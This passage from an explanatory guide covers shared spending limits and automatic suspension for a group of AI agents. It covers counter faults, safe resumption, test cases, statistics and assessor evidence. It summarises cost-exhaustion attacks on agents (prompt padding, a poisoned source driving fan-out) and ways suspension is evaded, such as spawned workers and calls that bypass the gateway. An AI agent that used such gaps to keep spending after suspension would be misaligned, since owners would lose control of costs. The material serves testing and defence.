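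A transaction with several steps needs safe stopping points. Suppose a worker files a contract by copying it to an archive, deleting the original and updating the index. If the suspension comes between the deletion and the index update, the archive holds the contract but nobody can find it through the index. The gateway can prevent this by reserving enough budget for all three calls, up to $1.20, before the first one starts. After a suspension, it lets the worker finish those calls and nothing else.

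If all 20 workers filed contracts at once, these reservations would tie up $24. Letting only five file at a time would reduce that to $6, but the others would have to wait. This exception also gives agents a way to keep spending after a suspension, so the gateway has to check that each call belongs to the approved sequence.

### Locked out by a counter

A faulty counter can suspend people who have used very little. On November 1, 2026, Grok Bot users complained that their weekly allowances had disappeared overnight. IBTimes UK describes several posts on Cursor's forum. One subscriber's bot had finished before midnight with roughly half the allowance left, but by morning the meter showed 100% and the subscriber was locked out, although no tasks had been running. Another subscriber's team stopped work because the meter moved back and forth between about 77% and 100% and nobody could tell how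 much was left.

The cause is disputed. Musk wrote that "The cost of serving Grok Bot was unsustainably high relative to revenue." TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* treats this as confirmation that he had deliberately cut the allowances. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Grok Bot Costs Are Unsustainably High* reports that Grok's official account gave two explanations: a change in allowances and a separate display fault that had shown high readings without affecting metering. According to the business site Under30CEO, which relies on another outlet's report, a Cursor staff member called the jump a fault and said that counters stayed too high even after the company marked a related incident as resolved.

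A smaller allowance could explain most of the jumps without any counting error. If the allowance is cut in half, someone who has used 50% of the old one has used 100% of the new one. Users reported jumps from 50% to 100%, from 44% to 87% and from 35% to 78%, all close to doubling. But a single cut can't explain a meter that moves up and down, or the user whose reading fell from 100% on Sunday to 52% on Monday. There may well have been both a cut and a fault. Nobody has audited any of these user-reported figures.

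Users of other services have made similar complaints. *Cursor usage tracking system showing erratic surge from 25% to 71%* reports that the biggest rise, from 25% to 57%, happened overnight with no activity. *[RESOLVED] Bug?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, describes a business customer whose settings menu showed quota remaining while the editor imposed a seven-day lockout.

An owner can catch some of these errors by recording dollars or tokens instead of a percentage, and by storing the limit next to the total so that a change in the limit can't look like a jump in consumption. The owner can also check the total against the gateway's count of calls. If the invented group has made 100 calls, they can't have cost more than $40, so a total of $60 must include other charges or be wrong.

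When the two records disagree, the gateway could slow the group down while someone investigates. That person should be able to let the group spend a small, fixed amount more, such as $5. If the high total is correct, the owner loses at most $5, which is a reasonable price for not stopping 21 agents because of a faulty counter.

### Letting the group resume

How a group should resume depends on why it stopped. After a heavy day of legitimate work, the group can start again at midnight with the next day's budget, or the owner can pay for more work that day. After a runaway, an automatic restart is risky because, if nobody fixed the fault, the hypothetical group could spend $60 in the first 14 minutes of every day until it reached its $1,400 monthly limit on the 24th.

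Snowflake's documentation includes a procedure that automatically restores access at the start of each month without checking why access ended. It also describes how an administrator can restore access for selected users during a busy period and set a second stop at 200% of the budget. That second stop would let the example group spend another $60. A smaller increase with an end date would usually be safer.

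After runaway consumption, the owner should find and fix the cause, then resolve any calls whose outcome is still unknown. One worker can then start with a small allowance, as in a circuit breaker's half-open state. If it finishes a review using a normal amount of resources, the others can resume a few at a time. The owner also has to deal with jobs that built up during the suspension. An hourly job that missed 14 runs probably needs to run only once.

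Restarting a worker from a record of its finished work is sometimes better than restoring its saved conversation. In the earlier example with a growing context, a worker that has made 20 calls would send 36,800 input tokens with the next one, costing $0.11. If it restarted from the original prompt and a 2,000-token record, it would send 6,800 tokens, costing $0.02. The saved conversation may also contain the errors or malicious text that caused the runaway, so restoring it could cause the same fault again.

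In Chen and colleagues' system, software builds a short record from fixed fields whenever a subtask ends normally. If the necessary facts don't fit, the host rejects the record or handles the case separately. It doesn't shorten the record silently, because the agent might then continue without knowing about a permission, a target or an unfinished obligation.

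## Testing that suspension works

The owner of the invented group now has a $60 limit, a gateway that reserves money before each call, and a sequence for suspending all 21 agents, but none of these has had to stop a runaway yet. Faults are easy to miss because the suspension system does almost nothing on a normal $42 day. The owner therefore has to cause a runaway on purpose, as cheaply as possible, and compare what the group spent with what it should have spent.

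### Four stages of testing

It makes sense to start with tests that cost nothing and to spend real money only after those pass.

| Stage | What is real | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated agents | The gateway and the shared record | Errors in arithmetic, locking and the order of steps | How real models, agents and bills behave |
| Replay of recorded runs | The costs | Where the limits would have stopped past work | How agents react to a refusal |
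| Deliberate faults | The gateway, the record and the network between them | Whether the limit holds when something breaks | Faults that nobody thought of |
| Live drill | Everything, with a small budget | Real delays, retries and charges | Rare failures, because few drills are affordable |

A simulated agent is a short script that requests one call after another from the gateway. A fake model returns a fixed reply at an invented price and keeps its own list of charges, which the test uses in place of the provider's bill. The test must use the same gateway and shared record that the owner will use, because a simplified copy can pass while the real software fails. A simulated clock lets the test cover a month of spending in seconds.

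A replay applies the limits to the recorded costs of past runs, in their original order, to show where the limits would have stopped the work. It is the best way to estimate how often a new limit would interrupt work on a normal day. But a replay can't show how agents would react to a refusal, because no agent is running and the call was not refused in the original run. A real agent might give up, call again, try another tool or start a helper. To test shared limits, the owner also needs timestamped recordings from all 21 agents, so that the calls overlap as they did on the day. Replaying the agents one by one tests only the per-agent limits.

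*Misuse-Resilience Testing*, part of a guide to AI security from the research organisation RAND, lists several ready-made tools for introducing faults. One of them, Toxiproxy, slows or cuts the connection between two programs, which is a simple way to imitate a delayed or failed meter. Among the others, Chaos Monkey shuts down machines at random, Jepsen checks whether a database stays consistent when parts of it fail, and JMeter sends many requests at once.

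For a live drill, the owner could create a separate key with $25 of prepaid credit, switch off automatic top-ups and set the group's limit to $10. The prepaid credit limits spending if the suspension fails. The group's limit shouldn't be much lower than $10, because each call reserves up to $0.40, so 21 simultaneous calls can reserve $8.40. With a $3 limit, only seven such calls could run at once, and the drill wouldn't test the group at its busiest.

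Zhang and colleagues ran five live sessions with a very low cost limit of $0.006. The sessions cost $0.0082 on average, 37% more than the limit. The excess was only about a fifth of a cent, so it is better to record overshoot in dollars than as a percentage.

### The first case: 21 agents that each try to spend $4.50

The most important case to test is group overspending that per-agent limits miss. Each of 21 fake agents tries to make 45 calls at $0.10 each, or $4.50 in total, which is below its own $5 limit. Together they try to spend $94.50, and the group must stop by the time it has spent $60.

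Each fake agent ignores refusals and attempts all 45 calls. If the agents stopped when refused, the test would give the same result whether or not the gateway enforced its refusals. The owner should write down the expected record before the test, because any plausible total can look like a pass afterwards.

| Entry in the record | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Calls requested | 945 |
| Calls completed | 597 |
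| Calls refused | 348 |
| Final running total | $59.70 |
| Highest total at any time, including reservations | $60 or less |
| Most spent by one agent | $2.90 if the agents take turns, and never above $4.50 |
| Reservations still open at the end | None |
| Reason for the suspension | Group limit |
| The fake model's own list of charges | 597 charges that add up to $59.70 |

The gateway starts a call only if the full $0.40 fits within the limit, so the last call starts at $59.60 and costs $0.10, bringing the total to $59.70. A different total helps to locate the fault. If the group ends at about $62, the gateway is probably checking only recorded costs, and the calls in flight took the group over the limit. A total several dollars too low suggests that the gateway suspended the group when calls only needed to wait for others to settle.

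The owner can then repeat the case with every call at the maximum price of $0.40. Each agent tries 11 calls, and the group should complete 150 of the 231 and spend exactly $60. If the software adds up fractions of a dollar, the last reservation may appear to exceed the limit, because computers round most such fractions slightly. Counting in whole millionths of a dollar avoids this error.

The owner also needs to run the case with the group limit switched off. All 945 calls should go through, costing $94.50 in total. If the group stops anyway, something else is limiting it, and the original test hasn't shown that the group limit works. Khan's unprotected version was a useful check of this kind because it overspent in all 30 trials, which showed that the test could detect the fault.

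In some of their live tests, Zhang and colleagues ran five attack sessions without their defence and five with it, and both groups averaged $0.0032 per session. The test setup ended the undefended sessions after two turns, and the defence also stopped its sessions at the second turn. The runs measured how quickly money was being spent, as intended, but the comparison doesn't show that the defence saved any.

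### The other cases

| Case | What the owner does | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous calls at the limit | Sets the total to $59.60 and releases 21 requests at once | Only one call starts, and the total stays within $60 |
| Spawning during suspension | Makes the coordinator start a replacement worker, and a scheduled job fall due, as the suspension begins | No new agent or job spends anything |
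| Restart | Restarts the gateway and all the agents at $45, and gives the agents new identifiers | The total still reads $45, and the group stops by $60 |
| Slow growth | Simulates a month in which each agent spends $2.80 a day | The $1,400 monthly limit stops the group on the 24th day |
| Delayed meter | Holds back every cost report for ten minutes | Calls wait, and the group stays within $60 |
| Dead meter | Cuts the connection to the shared record | No new calls start |
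| Second provider | Sends half the calls to another provider | The combined charges stay within $60 |
| Legitimate busy day | Gives the group $55 of normal work | The $54 warning goes off, and all the work finishes |

In the case with simultaneous calls, the test program should hold all 21 requests and then release them together. Otherwise, the timing may rarely be bad enough to reveal a fault. If a race condition shows up in 2% of ordinary runs, there is a 55% chance that it won't appear in any of 30 runs.

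Timing also matters for spawning, so the owner can repeat the case with the replacement worker starting at different moments, from one second before the suspension to one second after it. A worker that starts just before the suspension already belongs to the group, so the gateway has to refuse its calls as well.

If the meter reports costs late, the group should slow down but stay within its budget. At full pace, the agents make 150 calls in less than four minutes. The meter hasn't reported any of their costs by then, so the reservations fill the whole $60 budget, although the calls have cost only about $15. Further calls have to wait until the first reports arrive. Suspending the group at this point would keep it within budget, but it would be a false suspension.

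A meter that reports too little is harder to detect. If the fake provider reports half the actual cost, all 945 calls in the first case go through. The running total is $47.25, well below the limit, while the fake model's own list adds up to $94.50. The gateway cannot detect this from its own records, so the owner passes this test only if the regular comparison with the bill raises an alarm.

The second-provider case should include a call that bypasses the gateway and goes directly to the provider, and that call should fail to connect. The busy-day case is as important as the runaway cases, because without it a gateway that refused every call would pass almost every test.

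Faults can also happen at the same time. The nine cases form 36 pairs, and the owner can simulate most of them at no cost. A restart during a suspension is a good pair to start with, because the restart erases the suspension if the gateway keeps it only in memory.

### What to measure

Suppose an early version of the owner's gateway checks only recorded costs. In a live drill with a $10 limit, the recorded total reaches $10 while 20 other calls are in progress, and those calls cost another $2. The coordinator then starts a replacement worker that the gateway doesn't recognise as a member of the group. The worker makes three calls before the owner shuts it down.

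| Measure | Definition | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Overshoot | The final bill minus the hard limit | $2.30 |
| Time to last charge | From when the charges cross the limit until the last charge | 100 seconds |
| Share of agents stopped | Members that start no more calls, divided by all members, including new ones | 21 of 22, or 95% |
| Charges after suspension | The cost of calls already in flight and, separately, of calls that start later | $2.00 and $0.30 |
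| False suspensions | Normal runs that the gateway suspends, divided by all normal runs | 1 of 40, or 2.5%, in a separate test |
| Work recovered | Finished work that is still usable after the group resumes, divided by all finished work | Seven of eight reviews, or 88% |

The $0.30 is the smallest amount but the most worrying, because a worker outside the group can keep spending about $12 an hour indefinitely, while calls in flight end by themselves. If the owner had recorded only the total overshoot of $2.30, this fault would have been easy to miss. Counting only the original 21 agents would also have hidden it, because all of them stopped.

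The owner should read the charges from the provider's bill, since the gateway doesn't log calls that bypass it. Some charges arrive late, so it's worth checking the bill again the next day. Over several drills, the worst overshoot is a better guide to the budget than the average.

With reservation, the group shouldn't cross the limit at all. The owner can then measure the time from the start of the suspension to the last charge. The owner should also check recovered work for any actions that agents repeated after resuming, since filing the same contract twice may do more harm than losing a review.

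### A perfect score on 41 attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested the four limits described earlier by replaying past attacks with strict, moderate and relaxed settings. They had 80 files from past runs, but 28 contained only summaries. The remaining 52 included 41 attacks that lasted more than one turn. In all 123 replays (41 attacks with three settings each), one of the four limits would have prevented any further model calls. In a subset of 13 attacks, this happened at the second turn, or at the third if the attack began quietly.

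Counting the 123 replays as separate tests overstates the evidence. Each strict limit is lower than the corresponding relaxed one, so any attack that exceeds the relaxed limit must also exceed the strict one, and the replays amount to at most 41 tests. The 41 attacks also came from only six designs, and the same people designed the attacks and the limits.

A perfect score doesn't show that all four limits work, either. With a more lenient limit on tool calls, 40 of the 41 attacks triggered the growth limit first. To find out what the other limits contributed, Zhang and colleagues switched off one limit at a time, using the moderate settings and one recording of each design. The table shows the cost of each attack up to and including the call that triggered a limit.

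| Attack | All four limits | Without the growth limit | Without any one of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated padding | $0.022 | $0.151 | $0.022 |
| Padding in changing formats | $0.024 | $0.100 | $0.024 |
| Several tools in turn | $0.128 | $0.128 | $0.128 |
| Quiet start | $0.020 | $0.128 | $0.020 |
| Requests for long answers | $0.010 | $0.114 | $0.010 |
| Adapting to the limits | $0.008 | $0.117 | $0.008 |

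Without the growth limit, five of the attacks cost between four and 15 times as much. Switching off any one of the other three limits made no difference. This is good evidence that the growth limit is valuable, but the full replay would have given the same results if a bug had disabled one of the others. The attack that used several tools cost $0.128 whichever limit was missing, so at least two limits must be able to stop it at the same turn.

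The researchers then built the sequences mentioned earlier, which avoid the growth limit. In one, the prompt grew by 9,999 tokens a turn, just under the limit of 10,000. At the third turn, the sequence exceeded both the prompt-size limit and the $0.10 cost limit. The software checks prompt size first, so it reported only that limit. With the prompt-size limit switched off, the cost limit stopped the sequence at the same turn and the same cost. A log should therefore list every limit that a call exceeds.

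Smaller limits can also stop a test before it reaches the $60 daily limit. If the owner has an hourly limit of $20, the first test case will stop at about $20, so the owner has to spread the calls over several simulated hours or switch off the hourly limit for that test. The fake agents each try to spend $4.50 because at $5 their own limits might stop them.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence on live attacks. It stopped 23 of 25 sessions, and the provider rejected the other two because the requests were too large. In a different setup, the defence blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 harmless ones finish. The live tests are better evidence than the replay that the software can act between model calls. But neither the replay nor the live tests show whether a group of agents would stay within a shared budget, because each limit covered only one session. The code and data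 aren't public, so outsiders can't repeat the tests.

### Forcepoint's simulation

Forcepoint's 2026 simulation, described earlier, had a more striking result but is much weaker evidence. The research agent made 500 tool calls costing a total of $10 without limits, compared with one call costing $0.02 with them.

The $10 cost follows from the settings. The poisoned source never ran out of topics, so an agent that followed every suggestion was certain to reach Forcepoint's maximum of 500 calls. At $0.02 per call, those calls cost $10, and a maximum of 5,000 would have cost $100. Forcepoint researcher Jyotika Singh told SC Media that costs could rise much further without a maximum.

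Forcepoint also simulated the lookup tool instead of using a live website, and it had not seen a real attack of this kind. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a real agent would follow such a trail or how much that would cost.

The protected run is hard to interpret because it had three safeguards at once. Stopping after one call could also mean that the limits were too strict for any research task. A run with a harmless source would have helped settle this, but SC Media doesn't mention one. The simulation clearly illustrates fan-out, but someone choosing limits can't learn much from the difference between $10 and $0.02.

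### How many clean trials are enough

A test that passes several times in a row can still hide a fault that appears only occasionally. If suspension fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 30 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.5%. A system that fails at that rate has a 5% chance of passing all 30. For larger numbers of trials *n*, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

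| Independent trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

Showing that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails by chance, the owner needs 473 trials in total to support the same claim. If the failure revealed a bug, the owner should fix it and start counting again.

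The acceptable failure rate depends on how often the group's consumption runs away. If that happens four times a year, suspension would fail about once every two and a half years at a 9.5% failure rate, and once every 25 years at 1%. The higher rate may be acceptable if a separate limit at the provider caps the loss.

At almost $10 each, 299 live drills would cost about $2,900, or 48 days of the group's budget. The owner can instead run the 299 trials in simulation and use a few live drills to check that the simulation is realistic. Each case needs its own trials, because hundreds of successful restarts don't show how the system handles a failed meter.

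#### Repeats that add little

The formula assumes that the trials are independent. If the owner runs the same script 299 times with the same prices and timing, the result will probably be the same every time. Survey statisticians use a formula that also gives a rough answer here. If the owner repeats each setup *m* times, and the results of those repeats have correlation ρ, then *n* trials are worth about:

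*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent trials

Suppose the owner runs ten setups 30 times each, and the correlation is 0.9. The 300 trials are worth about 11 independent ones, so even if all 300 are clean, the failure rate could still be about 24%. To make the trials more useful, the owner can vary the cost and length of the calls, the order of the requests and the moment when a fault occurs.

Khan ran 2,628 simulated trials, with token counts modelled on 30 real runs, and presents them as a check of the arithmetic rather than as independent observations. The main independent evidence is the 160 live runs with varied output mentioned earlier. None overspent, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.9% if the runs were fully independent.

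Live attacks vary for a different reason: they may not work on the model every time. Zhang and colleagues ran one attack 11 times on Llama 3.3. In at least six runs, the attack added practically no input beyond the first call, but the worst run used over 2,400 times the first call's input. An owner who tried this attack once would probably have seen nothing happen and could have thought the limits had stopped it.

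#### False suspensions need even more data

The same calculation applies to false suspensions. Zhang and colleagues' growth check never triggered in one set of 210 harmless runs, and they put the upper limit on its false trigger rate at 1.4%. At that rate, the 21 invented agents would set off more than 100 false triggers a year if each did one run a day.

For the whole group, each normal day is one trial. The owner would need about 272 normal days (nine months) without a suspension to show that the $60 limit causes fewer than four false suspensions a year. Few owners have that much data before they switch the limit on, so most will have to start with an estimate and record every false suspension from then on.

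### What an assessor should ask to see

In the Secure Controls Framework's general wording, as reproduced on STIGViewer, an assessment determines how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended and producing the desired outcome". Someone assessing the group limit needs different evidence for each of these, beyond a statement that the limit exists.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
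|---|---|
| Is the limit in place? | Settings exported from the running gateway, the rule that adds new agents to the group, and a list of every key, provider and paid tool |
| Does it work? | Complete records for every test case, including failed tests, the software version and the run with the limit switched off |
| Does it control the cost? | Bills for the drills and for recent months, a comparison with the running totals, and a log of every real suspension |

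Watching a test is also worthwhile, because the assessor can change a number at the last minute, making a record prepared in advance useless. For example, if the group's limit in the first case is changed from $60 to $37, the total should end at $36.70.

Searching code for limits is a poor substitute for testing them. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public repositories of software for connecting agents to tools and found signs of a relevant limit in 71. The scan matched patterns in the code, so a match doesn't mean the limit works, and software without a match may depend on a limit elsewhere, such as in a gateway.

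The assessor should also ask who responds to a suspension. Singh, quoted by SC Media, considers deciding who is responsible harder than the technical design, because security teams rarely watch cloud bills and finance teams rarely review how agents work. The evidence could be the name of the person who receives the alert and a record of how quickly they responded in a drill.

#### Published procedures

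The published text of AAT-28.3, the Secure Controls Framework control on automatic suspension, includes no test procedure, number of trials or acceptable overshoot.

The framework has separate material for assessors. ComplianceForge, which sells documents based on the framework, describes assessment objectives, which are criteria for judging controls, and a list of evidence to request. grcengclub's *SCF API*, a machine-readable copy of release 2026.1, lists 5,776 objectives for 1,468 controls, about four per control, organized by control number. The Secure Controls Framework's *Assessment Objectives (AO)* control calls for assessors to use defined objectives "when available", so an assessor should look for any under AAT-28.3 before writing new ones, though someone still has to turn the criteria into tests.

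Other documents can help with testing suspension. The Secure Controls Framework's *Specialized Assessments* control covers both load testing and AI, and the SCF Council's *Cybersecurity & Data Protection Assessment Standards (CDPAS)* (2026) is a general standard for assessments. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide* has one test for resource exhaustion and another for limits on agents' behaviour.

Before using a test from any source, the assessor should check whose consumption it adds together. For example, a control from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, limits how often "any single entity" can call a cloud function. If each agent counts as one entity, all 21 agents in the invented example could pass a test of that limit while the group spent $94.50. A suitable test for the group would require the combined charges of all members, including any that start during the test, to stay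 within $60 on the provider's bill.

Automatic suspension and a manual stop also need separate tests, because showing that automatic suspension works doesn't show that a person can find and use the manual switch. myctrl.tools' *Agent Kill Switch / User Control* reproduces another of the framework's controls, under which authorised people must be able to halt agents immediately.

### When to test again

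The simulated cases cost nothing, so they can run automatically whenever someone changes the gateway, the shared record or the agents' code. A monthly replay of recent days shows whether the limits still suit the group's normal work. A live drill every three months would cost about $40 a year. The owner should also run one after adding a provider, a model or a paid tool.

The owner should repeat the boundary case with the new maximum cost whenever the provider changes its prices or its tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. If a price increase means a call can now cost $0.60, a gateway that still reserves $0.40 can let the group exceed its budget. Khan warns that after a tokenizer change, cost estimates based on the old tokenizer may also be too low.

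Adding agents to the group is another reason to test again. With 42 agents instead of 21, simultaneous calls can reserve $16.80, so calls start to wait earlier in the day and a late check could let spending overshoot the limit by twice as much. The owner can also calculate the same six measures from the records of a real suspension and add the recording to the monthly replay.
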